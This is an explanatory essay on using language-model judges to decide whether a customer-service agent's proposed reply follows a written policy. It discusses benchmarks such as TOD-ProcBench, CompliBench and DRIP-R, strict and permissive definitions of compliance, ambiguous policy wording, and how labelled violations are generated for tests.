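# Using a language model to judge whether a customer-service agent's next response follows a written policy

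## What the judge reads and what it decides

Companies that answer customers by chat or telephone usually give their agents a written policy for each type of request, which sets out what to ask the customer, what to check, what to offer and in which order. Support that follows a policy is called scripted, although the script normally fixes the steps and leaves the wording to the agent. The agent may be a person or a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Companies and researchers have begun to use a separate language model as a judge. The judge reads the conversation so far, the policy for the request and the agent's proposed next message, and decides whether that message complies with the policy. It answers yes or no, often after writing out its reasons.

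Supervisors can make the same check by hand, but not on every message. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) note in *Willful Disobedience* that a real deployment can generate thousands of recorded conversations a day.

A company can be held responsible for a wrong message. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt bought two Air Canada flights, relying on the airline's website chatbot. It had told him that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the airline's policy excluded claims made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02 (Rivers, 2024).

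### A policy and a conversation

Research on such judges needs examples of agents working under a policy, but companies rarely publish such conversations. *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (ABCD; Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides 10,042 staged conversations in which one person plays a customer of a fictitious online retailer and another plays its support agent. The agents were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had to score at least 80% on a 20-question quiz about the retailer's procedures. Only one candidate in five passed. The people playing customers got a line or two describing their problem and did not know the procedures.

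In each conversation, the agent first worked out which of 55 intents, or types of request, the customer had. The intent isn't always obvious, since a customer who asks about a recent purchase may mean any of a dozen things. The agent then looked up the intent in a manual, the Agent Guidelines, and carried out the actions listed there, clicking a button for each. The 30 possible actions include pulling up an account, verifying an identity and offering a refund.

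Chen and colleagues stress that the order of the actions matters. For example, verifying a customer's identity after resetting the password does not protect the account. The correct actions also depend on the customer's situation. One page of the manual deals with customers who believe that the retailer has added an unknown service to their account. The agent asks how they heard about it and then queries the system to check whether they are right. If they are, the agent removes the service and refunds $40. If they are not, the agent explains the mistake, and the explanation differs according to whether they heard about the service by email, from a spouse or from the press.

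A bare list of actions loses most of this detail. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025), a test set from Amazon, therefore gives each of the 55 intents a fuller policy of nested if-then statements. A language model wrote each policy from ABCD conversations on the same intent, 146 on average, so the policies are reconstructions of what agents did, not documents issued by a company. Human annotators compared the policies with 1,004 of the conversations. By majority vote, the policy matched the conversation in 82% of cases and lacked something important in 15%. The researchers kept 769 pairs they considered high quality.

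One of the policies covers a customer who wants to change the phone number on an account. In slightly shortened form, the agent has to:

1. ask for the customer's full name or account ID;
2. pull up the account;
3. get the phone number currently on it;
4. verify the customer's identity with two or three items out of zip code, PIN, username, password, email address and a previous order ID;
5. if the identity checks out, take the new number and update the account;
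6. if it does not, explain politely that the change is impossible without verification, and offer another attempt or a different way to reach support.

In the conversation that goes with this policy, a customer writes that the phone number on file is wrong and needs fixing. The agent offers to help and asks whether the phone number is the only thing to change, and the customer confirms that it is. The agent then asks for a full name or account ID, and the customer gives the name Albert Sanders. A system entry records that the account is open. Steps 1 and 2 are done, and it is the agent's turn.

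The human agent in ABCD then asked for the current phone number on the account, which is step 3. Ghazarian and colleagues pair that reply with a violation, in which the agent says they have opened the account and asks Albert for the new number. This second reply skips the identity check, so anyone who knew Albert Sanders's name could have the phone number on the account replaced, and perhaps use the new number to get into the account later. The reply is still friendly and on topic, and a real customer would probably prefer it because it is quicker.

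Even this short policy can be read in two ways. An agent with the account open could presumably see the current number on the screen, in which case step 3 would need no message and asking for the zip code would be a sensible next response. The human agent evidently took step 3 as a question for the customer. A judge has to choose one reading before it can give a verdict.

### Three inputs and one answer

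The judge in TOD-ProcBench receives the conversation, the response and the policy (or the part that bears on the request), each in its own pair of tags. Ghazarian and colleagues instruct it to find where in the policy the conversation has reached, identify the next action, and check the response against that action. By their strict standard, a response complies only if it carries out exactly that action.

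The judge needs the conversation because whether a response follows the policy can depend on when the agent says it. "What new phone number would you like?" is a violation right after step 2, but it is what the policy requires once Sanders has supplied a zip code and an email address. The judge also needs the policy itself, because general good sense is no substitute for it. A judge could not work out from ordinary courtesy that this retailer requires two or three identifying details, or that silver members may return goods for six months and bronze members for 90 days.

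The judge has only the text up to and including the message in question, so it must find any fault in the message itself. It lacks information that a supervisor reviewing a complaint would have, such as the reply the human agent actually gave, how the customer reacted, and what happened to the account.

### What a verdict is for

A verdict has three main uses. The most direct is to check a response before the customer sees it. Ghazarian and colleagues refer to this use when they call the judge a quality verifier during inference, meaning while the agent model is producing its answers. After a "no", a company could have the agent model try again or pass the conversation to a person. Because the customer is waiting during the check, the judge has limited time to reach a verdict.

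Companies can also score finished conversations to find out which policies their agents break and how often. Speed matters less at this stage, but the messages can't be taken back. AgentPex, a tool from Sharma and colleagues, checks records of such conversations. It extracts checkable rules from the agent's standing instructions, and then several judges each compare the record with one set of rules.

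The third use is as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, something rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. In *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023) produced the ratings with ComplianceScorer, a small language model they had trained to recognise whether a stretch of conversation carries out a given action. An agent model trained on those ratings scored higher on ComplianceScorer than versions that had only learned to imitate human agents. That result is weak evidence, since the model was trained to raise that score. Better evidence comes from human annotators, who looked at 100 outputs from each model and also found the trained agent more compliant. In *CompliBench*, a test set from UC Santa Barbara and the contact-centre software company Cresta, Yang, Yao and colleagues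 (2026) proposed using their method of generating labelled conversations to train judges for this purpose.

Min and colleagues point out that some actions take more than one message, a difficulty that affects all three uses. An agent who must verify an identity may ask for a name, an email address and an order number in separate messages, waiting for a reply after each. Min and colleagues therefore rated whole blocks of conversation, each running from one completed action to the next. A judge that looks at a single response has to decide whether asking only for a zip code, in the phone-number case, counts as carrying out step 4 or just starting it.

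### Solving the problem is a different matter

The more common test of a customer-service agent is whether it completed the task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the company's database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in. The agent passes if, for example, it has cancelled the right flight and recorded the right refund. The successor test, τ²-bench, also requires certain plain-language assertions to be true, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). However, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that most τ-bench tasks leave such checks out of the main score. Comparing two database states is appealing because it needs no judge and leaves little room for dispute.

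But it cannot distinguish the two replies to Albert Sanders, because if the customer is honest, both conversations end with the same new number in the same field. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from banking. Two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised transaction and leave identical records, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. US rules require the customer to be told both when a bank asks for such confirmation.

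Yu and colleagues ran seven models, including GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and the much older GPT-4o mini, through 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. They scored outcome and process separately, so their results show how often the two disagree.

| Result | Runs | Share of all 840 |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 582 | 69% |
| Right outcome, but at least one process failure | 466 | 55% |
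| Right outcome and right process | 116 | 14% |

Four in five of the apparent successes involved a breach of procedure. The choice of measure also affected how the agents compared. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied on outcomes at 77.5%, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 22% of its runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13%.

A run fails if it misses a single requirement, however minor, so the table shows how often something went wrong, not how badly. Most of the gap also depends on a language-model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 466 rejected runs, 329 were rejected only by the judge, and fixed rules caught the rest, whether or not the judge rejected them too. An expert who reviewed 120 runs upheld about 95% of the judge's failure verdicts, but the researchers had used those same runs to refine the judge. Using a newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, on 720 of the runs only changed the share passing both checks from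 13.9% to 14.7%. There is therefore little doubt that the gap exists, though its exact size is open to dispute.

A disagreement between scores can also seem petty in its details. Sharma and colleagues describe an airline customer with seven reservations who asks the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and earns a perfect τ²-bench score, but AgentPex gives the same conversation 85 out of 100. The agent had written to the customer in the same message as it called a software tool, which its instructions forbade. It had also said that the itinerary now made more sense, which counted as a subjective comment, and had not looked up the reservations again after cancelling. Checking them again is good practice, but that requirement came from a plan that AgentPex's own language model had written for the task. If a judge enforces unreasonable requirements,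 its verdicts will be unreasonable too.

A response can also follow the policy and leave the customer dissatisfied. If Albert Sanders cannot give two identifying details, the policy requires the agent to refuse his request, and his problem goes unsolved. In ABCD, one customer wants to extend a subscription, but the manual does not allow the agent to help. Scoring these conversations by customer satisfaction would penalize the agent for following the policy.

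Yang and colleagues' test instead has the judge read a finished conversation and label every agent turn with the rule that governs it and whether the agent broke that rule. By their strictest measure, the judge succeeds only if every label is right. A judge that is right about 95% of single turns, with independent errors, would label a conversation of sixteen agent turns without a mistake only 44% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models they tested in April 2026, labelled every turn correctly in 49% to 57% of conversations, depending on the industry. A judge can therefore score low on whole conversations and still be fairly good at judging individual messages, which are what a company has to send or hold back.

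## What it means for a single response to comply

Asking a judge whether a response "follows the policy" leaves much undecided, so we need a more exact definition. Let h be the conversation so far, P the policy, and A(h, P) the set of steps that P permits next. Let S(r) be the set of steps the agent carries out in response r. The response complies if every step in S(r) is in A(h, P) and nothing the agent says in r contradicts P.

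An agent who takes the right step but gives the wrong content fails the condition on statements. In an example from Ghazarian and colleagues' instructions to the judge, a customer has waited five days for a pair of boots, and the policy requires the agent to explain that orders can take up to seven days. The agent explains that there is a wait but says it is three weeks. The condition on steps is harder to apply, because there are different ways to decide what belongs in the set A(h, P).

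### Strict and permissive rules

Under the strict next-step rule, A(h, P) contains only the first outstanding step whose condition holds. S(r) must equal A(h, P), so the response has to carry out that step and no other step. Under a permissive rule, A(h, P) contains every outstanding step whose prerequisites the conversation has met, and S(r) only has to be a subset of A(h, P). A step's prerequisites are the things that must be true or have happened before the agent may take it.

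In the phone-number example, Albert Sanders's account is open, and the agent has yet to get the current number (step 3) and verify his identity (step 4). Taking the new number has an explicit prerequisite, a successful identity check. No later step appears to depend on the current number. The strict set therefore holds only step 3, while the permissive set holds steps 3 and 4. Here are the verdicts on five invented replies:

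| Invented reply | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Could I have the current phone number on the account?" | Complies | Complies |
| "Could I have your zip code?" | Violation | Complies |
| "Could I have the current phone number and your zip code?" | Violation | Complies |
| "One moment, please." | Violation | Complies |
| "Could I have your zip code?", when Albert has already typed the current number | Depends on what counts as done | Complies |

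Both rules exclude the dangerous reply, which asks for the new number straight away. They differ on replies that do no obvious harm, such as asking for the zip code first, which protects the account just as well as asking for it second.

Asking for both at once saves Albert a message, and the human agents in ABCD often worked this way. One, handling a jacket return, asked for the customer's full name, username, email address and order ID together, although the policy lists the name as a separate step. When Ghazarian and colleagues had six language models write the next response, the models also tended to write long replies, because they had trouble picking out one action and covering only that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the early-2025 model that served as the judge, still counted such replies as compliant. Even under the permissive rule, the reply to Albert would fail if the agent added "and what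 new number would you like?", because that step is outside the set.

"One moment, please" carries out no step, so it passes if a response's steps must only lie within A(h, P), but fails if they must equal A(h, P) and that set is not empty. Ghazarian and colleagues had a language model remove greetings, acknowledgements and mere sympathy from their test, but a company that checks every message must decide how to judge such replies. A scoring guide in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) takes a middle course by letting the agent soothe or negotiate between steps and withholding the point only if it skips one. Another item in the guide gives no credit for "Your order is being processed, please wait", because that reply commits someone to contacting the customer again.

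Whether the last reply complies depends on whether a step is done when the agent asks the question or when the customer answers it. Yang and colleagues describe an insurance case in which the policy requires the agent to ask whether the caller prefers email or text message. The caller had already said "Could you email those to me?", and the agent just asked for the address. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, marked this as a violation, but the test's label is compliant. The label is surely right, because nobody benefits from asking again.

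Policies also leave out questions that agents have to ask. In TOD-ProcBench, the policy for missing orders has one branch for orders less than seven days old and another for older ones, but no step telling the agent to find out which applies. The human agent asked what the item was and when the customer had expected it, and this counts as compliant in the test. A strict rule, applied literally, would reject the question because it isn't in the policy. So under either rule, A(h, P) has to include questions whose answers determine which branch applies.

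The permissive rule is the better definition. Order matters where one step relies on another, and the strict rule treats every step as relying on the one before it. The two rules largely agree when a policy really does fix the order of all its steps. The strict rule's advantage is that the judge doesn't have to work out any prerequisites. A permissive judge has to infer from a bare list that the identity check must precede the change but the current number can wait, and it could be wrong. Perhaps the retailer wants the current number first as an unannounced test of whether the caller knows the account. Only the policy's author can settle that, ideally by writing the dependency down.

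### Universal, workflow and conditional guidelines

Yang and colleagues give their judges a document with three kinds of guideline. Workflow guidelines, like the phone-number policy, set out a sequence with a beginning and an end for one type of request, such as booking a flight. Universal guidelines, such as always showing empathy, apply throughout the conversation. Conditional guidelines pair a trigger with an action. For example, when a customer asks for a human agent, the agent must transfer them immediately.

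In a workflow, the next step depends on how far the conversation has progressed. A universal guideline adds no steps to A(h, P) but limits how the agent may carry out any step, so the judge has to check every message against it. A conditional guideline has no effect until its trigger occurs, and then it usually overrides the workflow. Once Albert asks for a person, the transfer is the only permitted step, and "Could I have your zip code?" becomes a violation. Even "One moment, please" may be a violation if the policy requires an immediate transfer.

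Several guidelines can apply to one message, but CompliBench gives each turn a single label, which cannot record them all. For example, an agent can take the right workflow step in a tone that breaks a universal guideline.

A conditional guideline is less clear when its trigger has not occurred. One guideline in CompliBench requires agents to recommend emergency services or a crisis line to customers who express an intent to harm themselves. A caller who had expressed no such intent asked how to reach emergency services in case of some future problem, and the agent gave the crisis-line advice anyway. GPT-5 classified this as a violation because the trigger was missing. The test counts it as compliant, which is correct in strict logic because "if X, do Y" does not forbid doing Y without X.

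In refund policies, though, "if" usually means "only if". A policy that allows unlimited returns "if membership is gold" plainly implies that bronze members don't get them, and Ghazarian and colleagues create some of their violations by applying one branch's action to a customer who belongs in another. As a rough guide, "if" means "only if" when the action gives away money or access, but not when it is harmless help. The wording is the same in both cases, so the judge has to infer the meaning from the guideline's purpose.

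### Forbidden acts and omissions

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, lists several ways to break a policy. An agent can do something the instructions prohibit, skip a required verification, fail to offer a benefit the customer is entitled to, or make an irreversible change without first disclosing a fee or getting a clear sign that the customer wants it.

The judge can find a forbidden act in the message itself, but it is harder to tell which response makes an omission a violation, because an agent who hasn't yet mentioned a cancellation fee may still do so. The violation occurs when the agent cancels the booking without having disclosed the fee, since the disclosure had to come first. Most omissions can likewise be treated as taking a later step too early, which the definition already covers.

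To comply, a response must also include any step that is due immediately or that the agent will have no later chance to take. A conditional guideline may require an action at once, in which case any other reply is an omission. The agent may also end the conversation while still owing the customer something, such as an offer or disclosure. A polite goodbye is harmless in itself, but it can make that omission final.

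### One message or a block of messages

When judging a single response, the judge treats the earlier conversation as fixed and rates only the new message. A message that asks Albert only for his zip code starts step 4 without completing it, but it complies because the agent can ask for his email address next. A judge that rates whole blocks, as ComplianceScorer does, can check whether the agent ever completed the step. A judge that rates single messages can't detect the fault until the agent asks for the new number after getting only the zip code. Stalling is even harder to catch because each "One moment, please" complies on its own, and only the repetition is a problem.

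Judging a response that comes after an earlier violation also requires a convention. Suppose the agent has skipped the identity check and Albert has supplied his new number. Updating the account is still a violation because the identity check hasn't been done, and the agent has to go back to it. A judge that only checks whether the response is the next step after the latest one would pass the update.

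Success on single turns may be weak evidence of success over a whole conversation. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models, two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3, on customer-support workflows written for the contact-centre software company Dialpad. They then scored 542 separate decisions, each made from a correct conversation history. Training raised the average success rate, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 28.5% to 47.7%. When the models had to continue from their own earlier messages, the best completed 8 of the 77 workflows that required software tools, and the other three completed 3 between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged none of the runs a full success.

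The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The replay used fixed customer messages and required exact matches to reference tool calls, so an agent could fail for choosing a valid alternative. The models were also small and did poorly even on single turns. Still, a company should judge the block if it wants to know whether its agents complete identity checks, but it has to judge each message if it wants to stop a bad one before the customer sees it.

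### Policies with more than one reading

P often has no settled meaning, though all of this assumes that it does. One of Yang and colleagues' airline guidelines says that when a caller wants compensation for a damaged mobility aid, the agent must "transfer to a human agent or claims workflow". A caller reported a damaged wheelchair, and the agent began taking down the claim itself. GPT-5 passed the reply because the agent had started a claims workflow. The test counts the reply as a violation because no transfer took place. The test's reading is more natural, but an airline could easily have meant GPT-5's.

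*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from such disputes. It uses Amazon's public return policy, which accepts most products within 30 days of delivery if they remain "in original or unused condition" but does not define the phrase. GPT-4.1 searched the policy for ambiguities, and two experts checked what it found. GPT-4o mini then wrote 500 return requests, each depending on at least one ambiguity, and the researchers narrowed them to 40. Pairing each request with ten customer personas gave 400 scenarios, in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent.

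In one request, a customer wants to return three items 11 days after delivery. Amazon has already warned them about frequent returns. They have tried the headphones for about two hours, used the wall adapter once and left the laptop cover unopened. It is unclear whether the headphones still count as "unused" after two hours.

Borkakoty and colleagues give each policy statement a set of plausible interpretations and define a request as ambiguous if these lead to at least two plausible outcomes, such as a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal or a handover to a person. Human annotators who reviewed ten of the requests found about four plausible outcomes for each, but disagreed about which outcomes were plausible in nine of them.

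GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each played the agent in the scenarios. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Much of this disagreement arises because the same model reaches different outcomes when a scenario is repeated. In 98 scenarios that were run three times, pairs of runs by the same model agreed between 29% of the time (GPT-OSS-120B) and 70% (GPT-4.1), while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other 21% of the time. The simulated customer also varied between runs, which accounts for some of the difference.

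The researchers chose the final 40 requests partly for low agreement, so these figures do not measure how often agents disagree about ordinary returns. They ran 60 candidates three times each and kept all 35 whose outcome varied, but only 5 of the 25 whose outcome did not. A smaller version, with airline requests and a policy based on Ryanair's, did not filter requests by whether outcomes varied across runs. In that version, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 chose different resolutions in 47 of 100 scenarios.

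DRIP-R has no correct outcome to compare against, so its judge, GPT-5.4, scores whether the agent's conduct is justifiable under the policy text. It scores each turn, the conversation and the final decision from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 often decided differently, but their final decisions scored almost the same (3.81 and 3.78), as they should if the score measures justifiability. Both models scored much higher on single turns (4.65 and 4.83), probably because most turns make no disputed claim about the policy.

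The scores are rough. Human annotators gave the same score only 23% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 72% of the time. Judge models from different companies ranked the conversations in a broadly similar order but differed in how high they scored them. On policy adherence, Mistral Medium 3.5 gave an average of 4.63 to conversations that the other judges scored at about 2.6.

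### Whether a yes or no still makes sense

Ambiguous policy wording affects fewer yes-or-no verdicts than these results might suggest, because most replies don't depend on the disputed words. If the agent asks how long the customer used the headphones, the reply complies under every reasonable reading of "unused". If the agent promises that Amazon accepts all returns for 60 days, the reply violates the policy under every reading. Only a reply that grants or refuses the refund complies under some readings and not others. A judge could therefore give such replies a third verdict, "disputed".

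O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, use a similar scheme for content moderation at Reddit. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, classifies a moderation decision as clearly authorised by a rule, one that an ambiguous rule could support, or supported by no rule. It also checks whether the opposite decision would be defensible. In a sample of 19,899 decisions weighted towards contested cases, the moderation model disagreed with human moderators 6,760 times, and the judge rated the model's decision defensible in 81% of those disagreements. That percentage depends on one small model's ratings, and a judge that searches for a supporting reading may find one too easily. Even so, the result is a reason not to count every disagreement with a human label as an error.

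Forcing raters to choose "yes" or "no" also distorts tests of judges. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that two people may both consider either answer reasonable but pick different ones when forced to choose. A judge's score then depends partly on which answer it picks in such cases. In an experiment with five commercial models rating toxic comments, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. They propose adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

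Judges seem to need that instruction. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), models compared pairs of answers using criteria that favoured different answers, without being told which criterion mattered more. In 29.8% of 400 such cases, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a verdict without stating the extra assumption behind it. Given only scores and an explicit rule to withhold judgement on conflicts, three reasoning models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But when GPT-6.1 Sol had real answers to read, it picked a winner in 16 of 45 conflicts despite the rule. Although the study tested comparisons rather than compliance checks, a compliance judge could similarly decide questions that the policy leaves open.

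A graded score is a worse solution. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) has its judge rate compliance from 1 to 5, which helps separate serious violations from small slips. But a 3 could mean either a small slip under a clear policy or a perfectly good reply under a disputed one. The company can correct the agent for the slip, but for the disputed reply it needs to decide what the policy means.

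The company must either send or hold each message, so it needs a rule for replies whose compliance is disputed. The rule should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, the company can hold a disputed promise of a large refund for a supervisor, but send a reply when the only dispute is which detail to ask for first. Even if each decision is defensible, the company may treat customers unequally. In DRIP-R, agents told to be very helpful refused fewer refunds than agents told to be direct, under the same policy. A judge that sees one response at a time cannot detect this inequality, because that requires comparing different customers' outcomes.

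Clearer policies reduce the number of disputed replies. When O'Herlihy and Català had their judge assess the same 37,286 decisions under increasingly detailed versions of one community's rules, the share with two defensible answers fell by 10.8 percentage points. They also argue that some vagueness is deliberate, because it lets moderators deal with cases nobody foresaw. A retailer may want the same freedom over returns. But if the retailer decides that two hours of testing still counts as unused, the judge can again answer yes or no about the headphones.

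## How responses with known violations are made

To test a judge, researchers need responses already known to follow or violate the policy. Yang and colleagues point out that having experts label every violation in real conversations is very expensive, and that privacy rules limit the use of customers' calls. TOD-ProcBench and CompliBench therefore generate violations instead. A language model alters the policy, an agent model writes a response that follows the altered version, and the judge is given only the original. In principle, the response must then violate the original policy, so nobody has to label it by hand.

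### Rewriting a human reply

TOD-ProcBench starts from the staged ABCD conversations. Ghazarian and colleagues cut 1,004 of them off at each customer turn, which gave 6,953 partial conversations, and took the human agent's next reply as the compliant response. After a language model had discarded replies unrelated to the policy, the rest went through four steps:

1. A model reads the conversation, the policy and the human reply, and picks out the part of the policy that the reply relates to, including the nearest "if" above it. Replies that match no part drop out, which left 3,310.
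2. A model alters that part, and the full policy with it.
3. A model revises the human reply as little as possible, so that it follows the altered policy and brings out the difference from the original.
4. A model checks that the new reply does not entail the old one, which would suggest that nothing important had changed. If it does, the pipeline makes another attempt.

The alteration in step 2 takes one of three forms:

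| Alteration | Original policy | Human reply | Rewritten reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | Orders can take up to 7 days | Asks which item is missing and when it was due | Tells the customer that delivery can take 11 business days |
| Replaced action under one condition | Gold members may return items at any time | Asks for an address for the shipping label | Denies that gold members have unlimited returns |
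| Action taken from another branch | Ask for the customer's IDs and verify identity first | Asks for the account ID and order ID | States the subscription fee and its due date |

In the subscription case, a gold member also named Albert Sanders asks when his annual fee is due and offers to pay it that day. His account is already open. Under the policy, the agent should ask for his name, account ID and order ID, verify his identity, and check the subscription in the system. If the subscription is active, the agent should then give the due date and the amount. The human agent asked for the two missing IDs.

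The extraction step picked out the first two actions, asking for the details and verifying identity. The alteration replaced them with two later actions, giving the due date and amount and then checking the subscription. The rewritten reply tells Sanders that $50 is due on March 1st and offers to look up his subscription to confirm. It discloses account details before the agent has verified his identity or checked whether the subscription is active. The amount and the date appear nowhere in the conversation, so the model evidently made them up. A judge might reject this reply without consulting the policy, because it is odd to announce a fee and then offer to look it up.

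The changed-number reply has a second fault. The customer has said only that her order never came, and the policy treats orders under seven days old differently from older ones, so the agent should find out how long she has waited before explaining anything. A judge could overlook the 11 and still reach the right verdict, so a correct answer on this item does not prove that the judge checks numbers.

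The violation in the phone-number case came from an altered policy, which replaced an action with an instruction not to get the current number. An agent who followed that instruction exactly would have gone on to the identity check and asked for something like a zip code, which complies under the permissive rule. The reply violates both rules only because the model that rewrote it also skipped the identity check.

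The pipeline generated 2,288 rewritten replies, 307 of which needed more than one attempt. A manual check confirmed violations in only 1,982 of them, or 87%, although Ghazarian and colleagues write that the instruction to follow the altered policy "implicitly guarantees" a violation. The test combines these 1,982 replies with an equal number of human replies, which serve as the compliant examples, for a total of 3,964 items. A judge that always answers "yes" would get 50% of them right. The best judge they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 76%.

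### Swapping rules during a simulated call

CompliBench uses no human agents. Yang and colleagues collected guidelines from real companies, removed identifying details, and had a language model expand them to cover ten types of request per industry, with three versions of the workflow for each type. For each conversation, they compiled a document with all the universal guidelines, one workflow and some conditional guidelines. They then replaced 30% of the workflow's rules with variants that violate the originals and, half the time, did the same to one conditional rule. They left the universal guidelines unchanged, such as the rule that agents must always show empathy, so the test contains no deliberate violations of them.

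Three models then act out the call. The first plays the customer and steers the conversation towards the altered rules. The second tracks progress and selects the rule that governs the agent's next message, and the third writes a message that follows that rule. The message is labelled a violation if the selected rule was altered, and compliant otherwise. Further models vote on whether each message follows its rule, and the third model rewrites any that fail until they pass.

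A variant's change must be visible in the agent's words, and following the variant must rule out following the original rule. If the original rule is "provide at most three options", the variant "provide only two options" fails the second condition, because an agent who offers two obeys both rules.

Two judges also check each variant. First, the agent model writes a new reply under the variant in a sample conversation. A content judge compares it with the old reply to decide whether the agent's behaviour has really changed, and a compliance judge checks it against the original rule. The variant passes only if the content judge finds a change and the compliance judge finds no violation. If no variant in a batch passes, a model revises them using both judges' comments, for up to three rounds.

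The finished test has 318 conversations: 85 from airlines, 111 from healthcare and 122 from insurance. Yang and colleagues report an average of 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations per conversation.

### Scoring turns and conversations

Yang and colleagues turn the judge's labels for each agent turn (the governing rule, and whether the agent broke it) into three scores:

- Strict guideline accuracy is the share of compliant turns on which the judge names the right rule and finds no violation.
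- Violation detection accuracy is the share of violating turns that the judge marks as violations, whichever rule it names. This is the detection rate.
- Conversation-level accuracy is the share of conversations in which the judge gets both the rule and the verdict right on every turn.

Under strict guideline accuracy, a judge gets no credit for rightly passing a polite goodbye if it matches the message to the wrong rule, so a low score does not necessarily mean many false alarms. Violation detection accuracy is more lenient because a judge can get credit for flagging a message for the wrong reason, and would score 100% by flagging every message.

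Conversation-level accuracy falls quickly as conversations get longer. If a judge's errors are independent and it is right on each turn with probability p, it gets all n turns right with probability pⁿ, which is about 43% for p = 0.95 and n = 16.6. With p = 0.99, it would still make at least one mistake in about 15% of conversations of that length.

Chen and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in scoring agents. Suppose a model always fails the third of four turns and gets the others right. It scores 75% by turn but 0% by conversation. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues start a fresh test at each turn and measure the fraction of the remaining turns the model gets right before its first mistake. The four results are 2/4, 1/3, 0 and 1, which average 46%. A compliance judge has less need of this compromise because a wrong verdict on a finished conversation doesn't affect later turns, whereas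 an agent's mistake can derail the rest of the conversation.

The published scores do not fit 16.6 verdicts per conversation very well. In healthcare, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on compliant turns and 95% on violating ones. With independent errors and the reported averages for that industry, it should have labelled at most 30% of conversations perfectly, but it labelled 57% perfectly. A simple explanation is that there are fewer turns to judge, though the errors might instead cluster in a few difficult conversations. Yang and colleagues also tested nine reward models, which are trained to score responses. In healthcare, every detection rate for these models is a whole number of 327ths and every conversation-level score is a whole number of 109ths, which suggests 327 violations in 109 conversations. The same arithmetic for all three industries gives 306 conversations with 2,713 agent turns and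 830 violations, or about nine turns and 2.7 violations per conversation.

The average of 16.6 may include the customer's messages, and the 3.7 may include altered rules that never came up. Over nine turns, a judge that is right on 95% of turns gets about 63% of conversations entirely right. The prediction for Gemini 3 Pro in healthcare rises to 53%, close to its actual score.

### Human replies that may not comply

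The compliant half of TOD-ProcBench is based on the assumption that the human agents followed the policy. Chen and colleagues trained their agents well and filtered the finished conversations for problems such as too few actions or copied text, but they did not compare each reply with the manual. They had also noticed that agents in a hurry tended to act on the customer's request without consulting the manual. To make them consult it, they paid a $1 bonus for identifying the request correctly, on top of the basic $1.50 per conversation.

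The bonus did not remove every deviation. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Turning Conversations into Workflows*, a Salesforce study, that ABCD agents reordered, skipped or merged steps, and that customers gave information before agents asked for it. Because of these deviations, the researchers used language models to generate a second set of conversations that strictly followed the workflows.

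Even if a tenth of the human replies in TOD-ProcBench were really violations, a perfect judge would still score 95%, far above the best judge's 76%. Replies that merge steps could lower scores more. Ghazarian and colleagues prescribe a strict next-step rule, under which the judge should reject a reply that covers two or three steps at once. Their test counts such a reply as compliant if a human wrote it, so a judge that follows the rule is marked wrong.

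The policies also add some uncertainty, because a language model reconstructed them from the conversations. A habit that many agents shared may have become part of the policy, while one agent's shortcut still counts as a deviation. Human annotators approved 769 of the 1,004 pairs of policy and conversation, but the 6,953 partial conversations come from all 1,004, so some items may depend on a policy that the annotators did not approve.

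The two halves of the test also differ in style. In the published examples, the human replies are short and all in lower case, while the rewritten ones have capital letters, full punctuation and a professional tone. A judge that favours polished writing would therefore tend to pass the violations, and one trained on these items could learn to recognise machine-written text and score well without using the policy.

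### Violations that a judge missed

CompliBench has the opposite weakness, which is in its violations. Its compliance judge is meant to let through variants whose violations are hard to spot, but it also lets through variants that produce no violation. The test contains genuine violations only where the judge missed them, so a judge that made no mistakes would leave it with none.

Yang and colleagues had a human expert check 100 of the judge's decisions on airline variants, and the expert agreed with 84. They do not say how many of the 16 disagreements were violations the judge missed. Suppose, for example, that the judge had passed 20 of the 100 replies. Even if all 16 disagreements were missed violations, the other four of those 20 would break no rule but would still enter the test as violations. If some of the 16 were false alarms, a larger share of the labels would be wrong.

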